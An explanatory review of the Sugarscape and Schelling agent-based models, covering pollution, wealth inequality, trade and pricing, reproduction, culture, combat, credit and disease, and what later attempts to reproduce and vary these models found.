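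Epstein and Axtell then let the pollution spread. At regular intervals, each square takes on the average pollution of its four neighbours. If one square has 6 units and the squares around it are clean, the polluted square drops to 0 and each neighbour receives 1.5. Pollution soon covers the landscape more or less evenly, many agents return to the sugar-rich areas, and everyone's welfare declines as pollution keeps rising.

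Flight from pollution is less of a discovery than the waves are, because the revised movement rule makes agents avoid polluted squares. The pollution does them no physical harm. The book's rule, as Kehoe quotes it, does not affect a square's regrowth, although Kremer-Herman and Gupta describe pollution as permanently damaging it. An agent that ignored pollution would collect more sugar than one that fled. The run does show how a dislike of polluted places can move a population off its best land, and how spreading the pollution can bring it back.

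Epstein and Axtell interpret the rising pollution as a tragedy of the commons, in which each user of a shared resource acts in its own interest and all suffer. Agents cannot reduce their metabolism, so with a fixed population the only way to cut pollution is to harvest less. Epstein and Axtell suggest that agents with more sugar than they need could take only half of the surplus they find. This would lower their incomes, but everyone might be better off if the others compensated them. Rule M cannot produce such a bargain because the agents ignore their effect on others.

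### The wealth run

To study inequality, Epstein and Axtell fix the population at 250, close to the carrying capacity, with a = 1 and the usual ranges for vision, metabolism and starting sugar. Each agent also has a random maximum age between 60 and 100 steps. When an agent dies of hunger or old age, its sugar is not inherited, and a new agent with random characteristics and 5 to 25 units of sugar appears on a random vacant square. Without limited lifespans, agents that gather more than they burn would keep accumulating sugar, and the distribution of wealth would never settle.

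Wealth is at first spread evenly between 5 and 25 units, but it ends up highly skewed, with many poor agents and a few rich ones. Quinqueton reports that the Gini coefficient rises from 0.230 to 0.503. The starting figure follows from the set-up, because whole numbers drawn evenly from 5 to 25 have a Gini coefficient of about 0.23. The average difference in wealth between two agents goes from a little under half of the average agent's wealth to about equal to it.

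The rules strictly limit how rich an agent can become. The richest possible agent starts with 25 units of sugar, lives for 100 steps and ends each step on a full peak square.

| Metabolism | Largest gain per step | Most sugar possible after 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 325 |
| 2 | 2 | 225 |
| 3 | 1 | 125 |
| 4 | 0 | 25 |

A quarter of all newcomers thus can never become richer than they were at birth. In practice, agents fall far short of these limits, because most squares are poor and other agents get to the good ones first. In Runestone Academy's *Wealth Inequality*, a re-run with the same number of agents, the median agent had about 20 units after 500 steps, no more than some agents have at birth. Three-quarters of the agents had about 40 units or less, while the richest had over 150.

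Epstein and Axtell found that agents with above-average wealth often combined long sight with a low metabolism. The very richest had also started high on one of the hills and lived a long time. Agents get each of these advantages by chance, and few get all of them, so few are rich. The advantages also reinforce one another, because a frugal, far-sighted agent on good land gains more at every step and a long life gives it more steps. Every agent follows the same rule, so differences in effort or cleverness cannot explain the result.

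Income is much less skewed than wealth. Epstein and Axtell define income as the sugar an agent harvests in a step minus the sugar it burns. Since a harvest is between 0 and 4 and metabolism is between 1 and 4, income lies between −4 and 3. Wealth is starting sugar plus the sum of all past incomes, so a steady income difference of two units per step between two agents adds up to 160 units after 80 steps.

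Agents also accumulate wealth as they age, which makes the Gini coefficient harder to interpret. If identical agents started with 15 units, gained 2 at every step and were evenly spread in age between 0 and 80, their wealth would range from 15 to 175. The Gini coefficient would be about 0.28, even though every agent led the same life. Some of the 0.503 must likewise come from age differences, but the run doesn't separate this part from the inequality between agents' whole lives.

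Epstein and Axtell report a skewed distribution for wide ranges of agents and environments. MIT Technology Review presents the experiment as a test of the claim, dating back to the economist Vilfredo Pareto, that highly unequal distributions are a given in human societies, and Epstein told the magazine that the law held up in run after run. The simulated distribution only loosely resembles that of real fortunes. Pareto's distribution has no upper limit, whereas no agent in this run can own more than about 325 units, some sixteen times the median in Runestone Academy's version. The result supports the claim that random differences and enough time can produce a skewed distribution without trade, inheritance or exploitation. It does little to explain extreme wealth, which in real societies grows through investment and passes from parents to children.

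A skewed curve also does not show that real inequality arises in the same way, since other rules might produce the same curve, as with the retirement model. Epstein gives the example of a mathematical procedure that draws a convincing fern by plotting the tip first, then a few outer branches and a piece of root, although no plant grows that way.

### What rule M assumes about rationality

Rule M limits both what an agent knows and how much it has to compute. An agent with the best possible vision sees 25 squares, including its own, which is 1 per cent of the landscape, while an agent with a vision of 1 sees five. Each agent only has to find the largest number on a short list and, if there is a tie, compare distances.

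Within those limits, rule M is what a rational agent would follow if it cared first about how much sugar it can collect on this turn and then about the length of the trip. It is a poor rule for an agent that wants to live long or grow rich. Suppose a square to the west holds 3 units and is surrounded by desert, while a square to the east holds 2 units and lies at the foot of a hill. The agent goes west, collects 3 units, and on the next turn finds only the single unit that has regrown under it, for a total of 4. If it had gone east, it might have found a full peak square within sight and finished with 6.

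A little memory would help, since an agent that remembered the hill could return to it. Planning would help too, because an agent that knew how fast sugar grows could rotate among a few good squares instead of taking whatever is fullest now. The agents also have no model of one another. They treat an occupied square as an obstacle and don't predict where its occupant will go next or which squares a crowd is about to empty. Nor do they take their own needs into account. An agent with 200 units of sugar and a few steps to live heads for the fullest square, just as one about to starve does.

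The agents also have few neighbours. Quinqueton gives an average of 0.8 to 0.9 per agent immediately after a move, counting only the four adjacent squares. Agents affect one another almost entirely by occupying squares and eating sugar that others would have found. This is enough to produce the waves and the refugees, and it means that an agent with sharper sight can gain at the others' expense.

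More capable agents would not necessarily make a better-fed society. Epstein and Axtell cite an artificial world by Ackley and Littman in which a small population of very capable, highly competitive agents eventually died out. When less capable agents entered the same environment, their population grew and lasted indefinitely.

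## Sugarscape with trade, reproduction, culture, combat and disease

The agents in the one-resource Sugarscape compete but have nothing to exchange. In the fourth chapter of their book, Epstein and Axtell add a second resource, spice. Every agent burns sugar and spice at its own fixed rates, carries a store of each, and dies when either store runs out. The Centre for Interdisciplinary Science's *Complex Systems-Sugarscape*, the Leicester guide to Weaver's NetLogo version, describes the spice map as a mirror image of the sugar map. The sugar hills are in two opposite corners of the grid and the spice hills are in the other two, so an agent that stays on one hill needs luck, long sight or a trading partner to survive.

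### What a unit of sugar is worth

With two resources, the best square depends on what an agent already has and how fast it burns each resource. Epstein and Axtell combine these in a welfare function:

W = s^(m/(m+n)) × q^(n/(m+n))

An agent's stores of sugar and spice are s and q, and its sugar and spice metabolisms are m and n. For an agent that burns both at the same rate, welfare is the square root of sugar times spice. For an agent that burns three units of sugar for every unit of spice, the exponents are three-quarters and one-quarter, so sugar counts for more. Economists call this form a Cobb-Douglas function. Under the revised rule M, an agent calculates the welfare it would have after collecting the sugar and spice on each vacant square in view. It then moves to the square that gives the highest welfare, choosing the nearest if several tie.

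The marginal rate of substitution is the amount of spice an agent would give up for a little more sugar without any change in its welfare:

rate = (q/n) ÷ (s/m)

The numerator is how many steps the agent's spice would last, and the denominator is how many steps its sugar would last. An agent with 5 sugar, 20 spice and equal metabolisms therefore has a rate of 4. It values a square with 1 unit of sugar and a square with 4 units of spice equally, because 6 × 20 equals 5 × 24.

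Kehoe specifies the same rate but a different welfare function, which multiplies each store by its share of the total metabolism instead of raising it to that power. The shares would then multiply the welfare of every square by the same factor, so two agents with the same stores would rank squares identically even if their metabolisms differed. This is probably a slip, because the rate follows only from the version with exponents. Mesa, a Python library for agent-based models, uses exponents in the code for its *Sugarscape Constant Growback Model with Traders*.

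### The trade rule

After moving, an agent trades with any agents on the four adjacent squares. The appendix to the book, as Kehoe quotes it, sets out rule T:

1. The two agents compare their rates. If the rates are equal, they do not trade.
2. Spice passes from the agent with the higher rate to the agent with the lower one, and sugar passes the other way.
3. The price p, in units of spice per unit of sugar, is the geometric mean of the two rates, which is the square root of their product.
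4. If p is above 1, the agents exchange p units of spice for one unit of sugar. If it is below 1, they exchange one unit of spice for 1/p units of sugar.
5. They make the exchange only if it raises the welfare of both and does not make their rates cross. Then they start again at step 1. Otherwise they stop.

Suppose agent A holds 5 sugar and 20 spice, agent B holds 10 of each, and each burns one unit of sugar and one of spice per step. Their marginal rates of substitution are 4 and 1 spice per sugar, so the price is the geometric mean, 2 spice per sugar.

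| | A's sugar and spice | A's rate | B's sugar and spice | B's rate | Welfare of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 5 and 20 | 4 | 10 and 10 | 1 | 10 |
| After one trade | 6 and 18 | 3 | 9 and 12 | 1.33 | 10.39 |
| After two trades | 7 and 16 | 2.29 | 8 and 14 | 1.75 | 10.58 |
| After a third | 8 and 14 | 1.75 | 7 and 16 | 2.29 | 10.58 |

The agents do not make a third trade, because it would only swap their holdings, leaving neither better off, and A's rate would fall below B's. If they could split units, each would finish with 7.5 sugar and 15 spice and a welfare of 10.61. Rule T therefore gives this pair nearly all the welfare they could gain by trading with each other.

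The two computer-ready versions depart from the rule in small ways. In Kehoe's formal version, the pair makes the trade that causes the rates to cross and then stops. That would be harmless here, but two agents whose rates were already close could end up worse off. Mesa rounds quantities down, so at a price of 1.9 an agent hands over one unit of spice for one of sugar, but the program still records the price as 1.9. Mesa also lets agents trade with everyone within their range of vision, which gives them many more partners than the book's four neighboring squares allow.

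### How rational are the traders?

The agents accept only exchanges that benefit both sides, but they do not bargain. A would give up to 3.3 spice for the first unit of sugar, and B would accept anything over 1.1. If they bargained, A could offer 1.2 and claim to need nothing more. Under rule T, neither agent can bluff, hide its needs or wait for a better partner, because the formula sets the price. The geometric mean gives the same price whichever resource the agents count in. An ordinary average of the rates 4 and 1 gives 2.5 spice per sugar, but if the agents counted in sugar per spice, the rates would be 0.25 and 1, and their average would imply a price of 1.6 spice per sugar.

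A trade can raise an agent's welfare and still bring it closer to starvation. Before trading, B had enough of both resources to last ten steps without a harvest. After two trades, its sugar would last only eight. An agent trying to postpone starvation for as long as possible would judge each trade by the store that would run out first, and would have refused both. B accepts because the welfare function lets extra spice make up for lost sugar. Accepting is reasonable if B can expect to find more sugar, but B does not estimate its chances of doing so.

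### Prices settle, but some gains go unused

Textbook accounts of market equilibrium often imagine an auctioneer who calls out a price, asks everyone how much they would buy or sell at it, and adjusts it until supply equals demand. No one trades before then. Sugarscape has no auctioneer, and each pair of trading agents agrees on its own price. Epstein and Axtell wanted to know whether prices in such a market could still come close to equilibrium.

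For agents with this welfare function, one can calculate the price that an auctioneer would find. At any price, an agent wants to hold a fixed fraction a of the value of its stores as sugar, where a is its sugar metabolism divided by its total metabolism. Demand for sugar equals supply when

p = (sum of a × spice) ÷ (sum of (1 − a) × sugar)

with each sum taken over all agents. If everyone has equal metabolisms, this is total spice divided by total sugar. In the example it is 30/15, or 2, the same price that A and B reached alone.

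Trade in Sugarscape can bring prices close to equilibrium. In the NetLogo version that the Centre for Interdisciplinary Science describes, agents at first trade heavily and at very different prices as they exchange their initial endowments for a better mix. Trading volume then drops to a roughly constant level and prices stay near 1, the equilibrium price when the two resources are equally plentiful and agents need them equally. If one resource grows back more slowly, its price rises. Epstein and Axtell also found that the average price approaches equilibrium, although individual trades continue to scatter around it. Epstein (1999) later listed price equilibria in decentralised markets among the phenomena that agent-based models had generated. A later attempt to reproduce the trade result failed. It is also unclear how much the agents' maximising contributes, since other researchers have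 obtained prices close to equilibrium from simulated traders with no intelligence.

Agents can miss worthwhile trades even when the average price is right. Epstein and Axtell found that agents trade less than they would at the textbook equilibrium, and that all of them could be better off if they could coordinate beyond their own neighbourhoods. Suppose a third agent, C, holds 20 sugar and 5 spice and has the same needs as A and B. If A had landed next to C instead of B, the two would have traded seven times at a price of 1 and finished with a welfare of about 12.5 each. Next to B, with C out of reach, A gets only 10.6.

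As a result, agents with identical endowments and preferences can end up with different levels of welfare, which Epstein and Axtell call horizontal inequality. This would happen to two copies of A if one were beside B and the other beside C. In a market with an auctioneer, both copies would trade at the same price and end up equally well off.

An allocation is Pareto-efficient if nobody can be made better off without making somebody else worse off. According to the First Welfare Theorem, every textbook market equilibrium is Pareto-efficient. Epstein and Axtell quote the economist Duncan Foley, who argued in 1994 that a market in which prices remain scattered can approximate such an allocation but cannot achieve it. He proposed using the amount of scatter to measure the shortfall. Two agents who have paid different prices for sugar probably still value it differently and could gain by trading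 with each other.

The market also recovers slowly from shocks. When Epstein and Axtell disturbed it with a bout of pollution, prices took about twice as long to return to equilibrium as they had taken to leave it.

### More survivors, more inequality

Trade raises the carrying capacity of the landscape. The Centre for Interdisciplinary Science reports an average of about 115 agents without trade and about 130 with it, under otherwise identical settings. Without trade, an agent with plenty of one resource and almost none of the other would die before reaching a hill with the resource it lacks. Trading with a neighbour who has the opposite shortage can save both agents.

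Trade has a larger effect when survival is harder. Tyson's 1997 MIT Technology Review article, *Artificial Societies*, describes a population with poor vision and high metabolism that died out in run after run. When Epstein and Axtell allowed trade, the population fell at first, then rebounded and went through long-lasting cycles of growth and decline. In a similar set-up in the NetLogo version, where agents can also have children, the population crashes after one generation in about four out of five runs without trade and is usually extinct soon after. With trade, about four out of five populations come close to extinction but recover and grow well beyond their initial 500. The guide notes that the crashes are partly an artefact, because the founders all start at age 0 and reach the end of their lives at nearly the same time, between steps 60 and 100.

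Trade also skews the distribution of wealth further, and Epstein and Axtell conclude that there is a trade-off between equality and economic performance, though in their introduction they claim only that trade increases inequality under some circumstances. A society without trade may look more equal partly because its poorest agents have starved and no longer count in the Gini coefficient.

### From neoclassical agents to mortal ones

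Epstein and Axtell call their first traders neoclassical, after the standard school of economics, because these are the "orthodox" agents described earlier. They never die of old age, and they maximise fixed preferences determined by their two metabolisms. They differ from textbook agents only in what they know, since they see a few squares and trade with adjacent agents. Epstein and Axtell then made them less neoclassical, first by giving them limited lifespans, then by letting them reproduce and letting their tastes change with their culture.

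Each step disturbs prices. Mortality brings in newcomers who have not yet traded and whose stores may be badly out of line with their needs. Their rates of substitution differ widely from those of older agents, so their trades make prices vary more. Changing tastes move the equilibrium price itself. If A and B both came to put a weight of two-thirds on sugar, the price in the formula above would double from 2 to 4. As tastes drift, the average price follows a kind of random walk.

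The wider scatter in prices is more damaging to markets than the drift in their average. Scatter is a sign of waste because it means that agents still value the same resource differently and have not made the trades that would benefit them. A drifting average is no sign of waste, since the price of sugar should rise when agents come to want more of it.

Epstein and Axtell argue from these runs that if markets reach no equilibrium, their efficiency becomes an open question, because the case for leaving them alone rests on their reaching one. Epstein was blunter in the press. He told Tyson that the result challenges the efficiency of unregulated markets "at a very deep level", and in *The Gods of Sugarscape*, a *Science News* feature (Peterson 1996), he spoke of "how brittle traditional economic theory really is."

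In Sugarscape's trade runs, agents who are individually rational by economists' standards can still leave gains from trade unused if they deal only with their neighbours. Mortality and changing tastes widen the gap between these results and those of an ideal market. But the runs were not compared with a regulated market, and Epstein and Axtell did not show that any intervention would do better. Real markets also have shops, posted prices, money and middlemen, all of which carry information beyond immediate neighbours. Sugarscape has none of these, so it may exaggerate the losses.

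### Children and inheritance

The agents choose much less under the other social rules. To reproduce, an agent needs a neighbour of the opposite sex, and both must be of fertile age and hold at least as much sugar as they were born with. One of them must also have a vacant square beside it. Kehoe points out that the wealth condition appears in the book's main text but not in its appendix. In his specification, fertility starts between ages 12 and 15 and ends between 40 and 50 for females and between 50 and 60 for males. The child inherits its vision and its metabolism from one parent or the other. Each parent gives the child half the sugar that parent had at birth, so parents who started with 50 and 70 units produce a child with 60.

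Over generations, low metabolism and long vision spread through the population, because agents with these traits live longer and have the sugar for more children. The amount of sugar needed to have a child also determines how steady the population is. According to the Centre for Interdisciplinary Science, the population is fairly stable when starting stores are between 40 and 80 units. When they are between 10 and 40, children require less sugar, the landscape fills up, and the population rises and falls in cycles of about 120 steps, which is longer than any agent lives.

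Under the inheritance rule, a dead agent's living children get equal shares of its sugar, which weakens natural selection. Short-sighted agents who would have starved can live on their parents' sugar and have children. Tyson reports that average vision fell over time, while Peterson reports that it rose, but less than in a population without inheritance. The slower selection in the NetLogo version fits Peterson's account better. Epstein and Axtell used the result against Social Darwinists who oppose transfers to the poor on the grounds that selection improves the species. They noted that these critics don't mention that the rich dilute selection by leaving money to their children.

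### Tribes and combat

Each agent also carries a string of cultural tags, which are 0s and 1s. It belongs to the Blue tribe if it has more 0s and to the Red tribe if it has more 1s, and the number of tags is odd to prevent ties. At each step, an agent picks one tag position at random for each neighbour. If the neighbour's tag differs from its own, the neighbour's tag flips to match. Suppose an agent with tags 01100, which is Blue, stands beside one with 01110, which is Red. One time in five, the rule picks the fourth tag, and the neighbour becomes 01100 and turns Blue.

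Agents therefore become like their neighbours. In Schelling's model, an agent's group is fixed, and it moves to be near others of that group. In Sugarscape, an agent moves to find food, and its group changes to match that of its new neighbours. Territories of a single tribe can form even though no agent has a preference about its neighbours, and a map of them would look much like Schelling's segregated board.

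Under the combat rule, an agent considers the squares it can see, including those occupied by poorer members of the other tribe. The reward for moving to a square is its sugar plus the occupant's wealth, up to a fixed limit. Moving to an occupied square kills the occupant. The agent must rule out any square where it could face retaliation from a member of the other tribe who would still be richer than it after the attack. For example, an agent with 30 sugar that could win 12 would then have 42, so it will not attack if another member of the victim's tribe with 50 is in range.

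Combat is the one rule in which an agent considers what others might do next, and even here it looks only one move ahead. The rule is also one of the hardest to program from the book. Kehoe found that the book doesn't specify whether an agent checks for retaliation from its present square or from the one it would move to, or what it does if no square is safe. Peterson reports that some versions of the rule quickly lead to strictly segregated colonies, each on its own sugar hill, while in others one tribe wipes out the other.

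In the same article, Schelling observed that such models show that social norms can arise from very primitive behaviour, but not necessarily how they actually did. The economist Sidney Winter wondered whether some steps in human organisation, such as the emergence of governments, might require smarter agents.

### Credit

Older agents often hold sugar they can no longer use to have children, while younger ones have too little to do so. Under the credit rule, an agent too old to have children may lend up to half its wealth. A fertile agent may lend any sugar beyond what it needs to have a child, and one that lacks that much may borrow from a neighbour if it has enough income. The borrower repays the loan with interest after a set number of steps. If it cannot, it hands over half its wealth and takes a new loan for the rest, so a borrower with 20 sugar that owes 30 pays 10 and still owes 20.

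A hierarchy forms, with agents who only lend at the top, agents who both lend and borrow in the middle, and agents who only borrow at the bottom. In the version that the Centre for Interdisciplinary Science describes, the proportions remain steady even when slower growback reduces the population. Inheritance shrinks the groups of lenders, and most agents then neither lend nor borrow, probably because fewer agents need a loan when they inherit wealth. The agents lend and borrow automatically according to their age and wealth, without weighing the interest rate against the value of having a child sooner or the risk that a borrower will die in debt. The hierarchy comes from which agents happen to be next to each other.

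### Disease

Diseases are short strings of 0s and 1s, and each agent has a longer string as its immune system. An agent is immune to a disease if the disease's string appears within its own. Otherwise it is ill, and each disease raises its metabolism by one unit per step. Kehoe found that the book describes this penalty in its text but not in the rule. At every step the immune system finds the stretch of its string most similar to the disease and flips one digit to bring it closer. An ill agent also passes one of its diseases, chosen at random, to each neighbour.

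Suppose the immune string is 1100100 and the disease is 101. The closest stretch, 100, starts at the second digit, and flipping its last digit gives 1101100, which contains 101. The agent is cured after one step. But the original string contained 001 and the new one does not, so the agent has lost its immunity to the disease 001.

In runs with an immune string of 50 digits, the Centre for Interdisciplinary Science found that a population soon got rid of 10 diseases, while 25 persisted much longer and sometimes for good, because agents kept losing old immunities as they gained new ones. Diseases were also very unlikely to take hold at low density, in populations that started with fewer than 500 agents. Agents settle next to sick neighbours as readily as healthy ones, so the model leaves out the changes in behaviour that can alter the course of a real epidemic.

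### Schelling's model again

On most of Schelling's checkerboards, everyone in a group demanded the same share of like neighbours. Epstein and Axtell relax this assumption in their last chapter. They first ran the model with low demands, which left the board modestly segregated, and with higher demands, which left it much more segregated. They then drew each agent's demand evenly from between 25 and 50 per cent, which made some agents more tolerant than in the strongly segregated run, and asked which of the two earlier outcomes the new board would resemble.

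It remained highly segregated. This is less surprising when the demands are converted from percentages to whole neighbours. An agent with all eight surrounding squares occupied needs three like neighbours for a demand between 25 and 37.5 per cent, and four for one between 37.5 and 50 per cent. Almost no agents are content with two, so about half need three and half need four. These demands fall largely within the range of about 35 to 50 per cent, where Schelling had seen segregation rise steeply.

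Epstein and Axtell observe that somebody who saw only the final board might well conclude that almost every agent had demanded neighbours all of its own colour. Schelling gave the same warning about inferring motives from maps, but it is stronger here because the agents' demands varied. An observer cannot tell from the final pattern how mild the preferences were or how much they differed. Epstein and Axtell also asked whether a handful of "color-blind" individuals could reverse segregation. Their run does not test this, because even its most tolerant agents wanted a quarter of their neighbours to be like themselves.

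## Re-running the models and changing their rules

Sugarscape was a program of about 20,000 lines, but readers of Epstein and Axtell's book saw only a description of it. If a second programmer builds the model from that description and gets the same pattern, the pattern probably follows from the published rules rather than a detail of the original code. If the pattern doesn't appear, the description may be incomplete, or one of the programs may contain a mistake. The programmer can also change one rule at a time to find out which rules the pattern depends on.

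### What counts as the same result

Programs that use random draws rarely produce identical figures. Axtell, Axelrod and colleagues (1996), in *Aligning Simulation Models*, distinguished three standards of equivalence. Numerical identity means that both programs produce the same figures. Distributional equivalence means that the spreads of their results are statistically indistinguishable. Relational equivalence requires only that both models show the same relationships between quantities, for example that a measure falls as the population grows.

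They worked out these standards while trying to make Sugarscape reproduce a model of culture by Robert Axelrod, a political scientist. Axelrod's agents can be thought of as villages, each fixed in place on a square grid. Each has a set of cultural features, such as dress or language, and each feature takes one of several values. At every turn the program picks an agent, one of its neighbours and one feature at random. If the two agents share that feature, the first agent copies another feature on which they differ. Similar neighbours therefore grow more alike, and neighbours with nothing in common never influence each other. The number of separate cultures left at the end rises and then falls as the grid gets larger.

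To match this set-up, Epstein and Axtell fixed their agents in place, put one on every square, stopped the grid from wrapping around at its edges and replaced their own culture rule with Axelrod's. In 11 of 12 comparisons, statistical tests found no significant difference between the two programs' results. The exception was a 20 by 20 grid, where Axelrod's program left 16.25 cultures on average and Sugarscape left 9.23. The researchers traced the gap to a difference they had thought too small to remove. Sugarscape gives every agent one turn per round, in shuffled order, whereas Axelrod's program picks an agent at random for each turn, so some agents act twice before others act once. When Sugarscape used Axelrod's method, its average rose to 14.8 and none of the 12 comparisons showed a significant difference.

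A small sample makes such a test easier to pass, as Axtell and colleagues acknowledged, and nine of the comparisons used only ten runs of each program. The match is also no evidence for Sugarscape's own culture rule, which they had removed. They learned more by letting the agents move, which showed that the lasting diversity in Axelrod's model depends on villages staying in place. When 100 agents could walk around looking for sugar, the average number of surviving cultures fell from about 20 to 1.1, because moving agents keep meeting others they have something in common with.

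### Moving one at a time or all at once

The order of turns matters for Sugarscape's own results too. Kehoe sorted the faults in the published rules into unclear statements, missing information and a bias towards running one agent at a time. The disease rule, for instance, does not specify whether an agent that has become immune can still pass the disease on. The movement rule shows the bias, since it does not cover what happens when two agents want the same square. Epstein and Axtell avoided this problem by moving agents one after another, and noted that simultaneous movement would need an extra rule.

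Suppose two agents both see a square with 4 units of sugar, and the next best square holds 2. If they move in turn, the first takes the 4 units, and the second finds that square occupied and takes the 2. If they move simultaneously, both choose the square with 4. The program then has to decide which agent gets it and send the other to a square that is still free, and by then a third agent may have taken the one with 2 units.

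Kehoe (2017), in *Replication in Agent Based Models using Formal Methods and Multiple Updating Strategies*, programmed every rule except trade and compared four ways of ordering the moves. In one test the agents had a vision of 1 and a metabolism of 1 to 3, and no square held more than 3 units. The landscape supported these numbers of agents:

| Order of moves | Lowest | Highest | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
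| All at once | 127 | 145 | 137 |
| Row by row across the grid | 150 | 169 | 161 |
| Shuffled at every step, as in the book | 167 | 199 | 181 |
| Shuffled once, at the start | 172 | 198 | 190 |

In all four cases the population fell steeply and then levelled off, as Epstein and Axtell had found, but simultaneous movement supported about a quarter fewer agents than their method. Kehoe could not explain the gap. He suspected the rule for settling conflicts, which favoured the nearest agent, but choosing the winner at random made almost no difference. Longer vision raised the carrying capacity and higher metabolism lowered it, whichever order he used.

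One of the book's evolutionary results did depend on the order of moves. When agents have children, average metabolism falls towards 1 under every method, but long vision spreads only if agents move one at a time. With simultaneous moves, a far-sighted agent picks a rich, distant square that many others have also picked, and if it loses that square, it has to take a leftover. When the nearest agent always won, average vision even fell while the population was growing. Kehoe concluded that Sugarscape's results are robust to the order of moves, which is too strong given his own finding about vision.

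Kehoe also failed to get a stable population when agents could reproduce. His population collapsed within 2,500 steps in every run, whereas Epstein and Axtell's lasted and fluctuated only mildly. The population lasts only if females average slightly more than two children each in about 35 fertile steps. A small error in the set-up can upset that balance, and Kehoe had to guess the layout of the landscape.

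### Rebuilding the whole book

Kremer-Herman and Gupta set out to reproduce every experiment in the book. The version supplied with NetLogo covered only the second chapter, on survival and wealth. A Python version also covered the third, on reproduction, culture and combat. A Java version, which Epstein and Axtell told them was definitive, also covered the fourth, on trade, but left out combat. Kremer-Herman and Gupta's own program covers these three chapters and the fifth, on disease. They call it the first complete version since the original, though their comparison omits Weaver's NetLogo version, which includes trade, credit and disease.

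They first ran each experiment with one random seed, the number that starts a program's sequence of random draws. The same seed always gives the same run. To check that this seed was not a fluke, they repeated three experiments with 20 others:

- **Seasons:** All 20 runs produced the book's migrators and hibernators.
- **Reproduction:** Sixteen runs matched the book, in which a shorter fertile period causes large population swings that eventually die down. In the other four the large swings never occurred.
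- **Disease:** Eighteen runs matched. In the other two, disease killed the whole population, an outcome that the book does not suggest. Even with the first seed, only about 20 agents survived before the population recovered, so a little bad luck could have ended that run too.

These matches are looser than Axtell and colleagues' tests. Kremer-Herman and Gupta judged the runs by description rather than measurement, partly because the book describes most of its results that way. But their populations lasted, which suggests that the collapse of Kehoe's population is more likely due to his guess at the landscape than to the reproduction rule.

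Kremer-Herman and Gupta's clearest failure was in reproducing the economic results. Epstein and Axtell reported that trade and lending raise the carrying capacity by 10 to 25 per cent. In the new version the rise averaged about 3 per cent and never exceeded 5 per cent, and with a few random seeds the carrying capacity fell slightly. Kremer-Herman and Gupta suggest three reasons. Epstein and Axtell probably left out many design and configuration details to keep the book readable. They may also have written for readers trained in economics, whose background knowledge the two programmers could not reconstruct. Finally, the computers of the 1990s may have forced design choices that nobody would make now.

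All three reasons are guesses, and none identifies the missing step. One known difference is that the new agents trade in fractions, while the original ones traded in whole units, but fractions should make fair trades easier to find and so increase the gains. In Weaver's version, the gain from trade is about 13 per cent, which is within the published range. Trade can therefore produce the effect under some reading of the rules, but the published description does not guarantee it.

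### Equal agents and other landscapes

In the book's wealth run, agents differ in vision, metabolism and starting sugar. Stevenson (2021), in *Population and Inequality Dynamics in Simple Economies*, found that wealth becomes very unequal even without these differences. In Stevenson's model, every agent has the same vision and metabolism and starts with nothing, every square can hold the same amount of sugar, and agents reproduce alone.

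Inequality is greatest while the population is still growing, and it is lower when having children uses up a lot of an agent's resources. Stevenson's agents never die of old age, so one that keeps finding full squares can go on saving indefinitely. Some of the inequality must therefore reflect how long agents have lived, as in the original wealth run, but inequality can arise even when agents have equal abilities. Populations in this reduced model also settle, oscillate or die out depending on how readily agents reproduce. This makes it less surprising that programmers obtained such different population histories from nearly the same rules.

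The level of inequality depends heavily on where the sugar is. In *Space Matters*, Raimbault, Cottineau and colleagues (2018) generated 50 landscapes, from widely scattered sugar to a few dense peaks. On each landscape they tested 1,000 combinations of population size and starting sugar, running each combination 50 times, for a total of 2.5 million runs. They divided the change in the Gini coefficient caused by a new landscape by the variation caused by the other settings, so a ratio above 1 means that the landscape mattered more. The ratio averaged 1.30 and reached 2.98 for landscapes very different from the usual two hills.

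The landscape could even reverse an effect. As the population shrank, inequality fell on one scattered landscape but rose sharply on one concentrated landscape. An adviser using Sugarscape to predict how a smaller population would affect inequality could therefore reach opposite conclusions depending on the map. The ratios may exaggerate the landscape's importance, though, because Raimbault and colleagues did not vary vision, metabolism or the speed at which sugar regrows.

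### Fifty-four versions of Schelling's rule

Schelling's model is easy to program, and programmers have filled in its details in different ways. *The Varieties of Schelling Model Experience* (Boke, Sorochkin and colleagues, 2026) compares 54 versions that differ in four rules. Depending on the version, a discontented agent searches the nearest vacancies first, favours nearby ones, or looks anywhere. It accepts any vacancy, any improvement, or only a square that meets its demand. It can inspect one vacancy, a limited number, or as many as it likes. A square holds either one agent or several.

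For each version they looked for phase transitions, which are abrupt changes in a system's overall state when some quantity passes a critical value, as when water freezes at 0°C. Here the quantity is the agents' demand, and the state is how segregated the board becomes.

| Phase transitions | Versions | What happens as the demand rises |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | The board stays mixed |
| One | 14 | The board becomes segregated at a demand of 35 to 50 per cent |
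| Two | 20 | The board becomes segregated, then stays mixed once the demand passes 50 to 80 per cent |
| None or two | 10 | The result depends on how far agents search |

The second transition is odd because very demanding agents end up in mixed neighbourhoods. If agents accept any vacancy, they keep moving and never settle. If they accept only a square that meets their demand, as Schelling's do, a random board may have no such square, so everyone stays put, discontented. We therefore can't infer mild preferences from a mixed map or strong ones from a segregated map. The second transition disappears when agents also accept squares that are better than their current one but still fall short of their demand.

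Boke and colleagues regard the versions with one transition as the sound ones because they best capture the behaviour the model is meant to study. That is a reason to prefer them for studying Schelling's effect, but not evidence that people search for homes as these versions assume. Their result also makes it risky to combine findings from different papers, since well-known studies use rules from at least two of the classes.

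### Search, neighbourhood and vacant squares

How far agents search affects how easily a board segregates. In Boke and colleagues' main runs, where each agent's neighbourhood covers more than 300 squares, segregation begins at a demand of about 35 per cent if agents search the whole board and about 45 per cent if they search the nearest squares first. An agent that moves a short distance keeps many of its old neighbours and affects only the area nearby. None of the 54 versions penalises agents for moving, but searching the nearest squares first has some of the effect that a penalty for distance would have.

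Schelling's agents searched the nearest squares, but with only eight squares in a neighbourhood the transition comes at about 30 per cent. On a random board with equal groups, an agent with six neighbours that demands 35 per cent of its own kind needs three like neighbours and falls short about one time in three. With 150 neighbours, it needs 53 and falls short less than one time in 5,000. Small neighbourhoods therefore provide many more discontented agents to start the chain of moves, and each move has a larger effect on the mix around nearby agents.

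Vacant squares give agents somewhere to move, but they also leave each agent with fewer neighbours, which has the same effect as shrinking the neighbourhood. Boke and colleagues separated these two effects by letting several agents share a square. They found that easier movement had a strong effect only with unrealistic settings or with rules from the classes they considered unsound. At the extremes, however, the number of vacancies can decide the outcome. According to Raimbault and colleagues' summary of *Phase diagram of a Schelling segregation model*, a board with less than 20 per cent vacant squares freezes if agents demand more than 70 per cent similar neighbours. If more than 65 per cent of the squares are vacant and agents demand more than half, the groups form clusters separated by wide areas of empty land.

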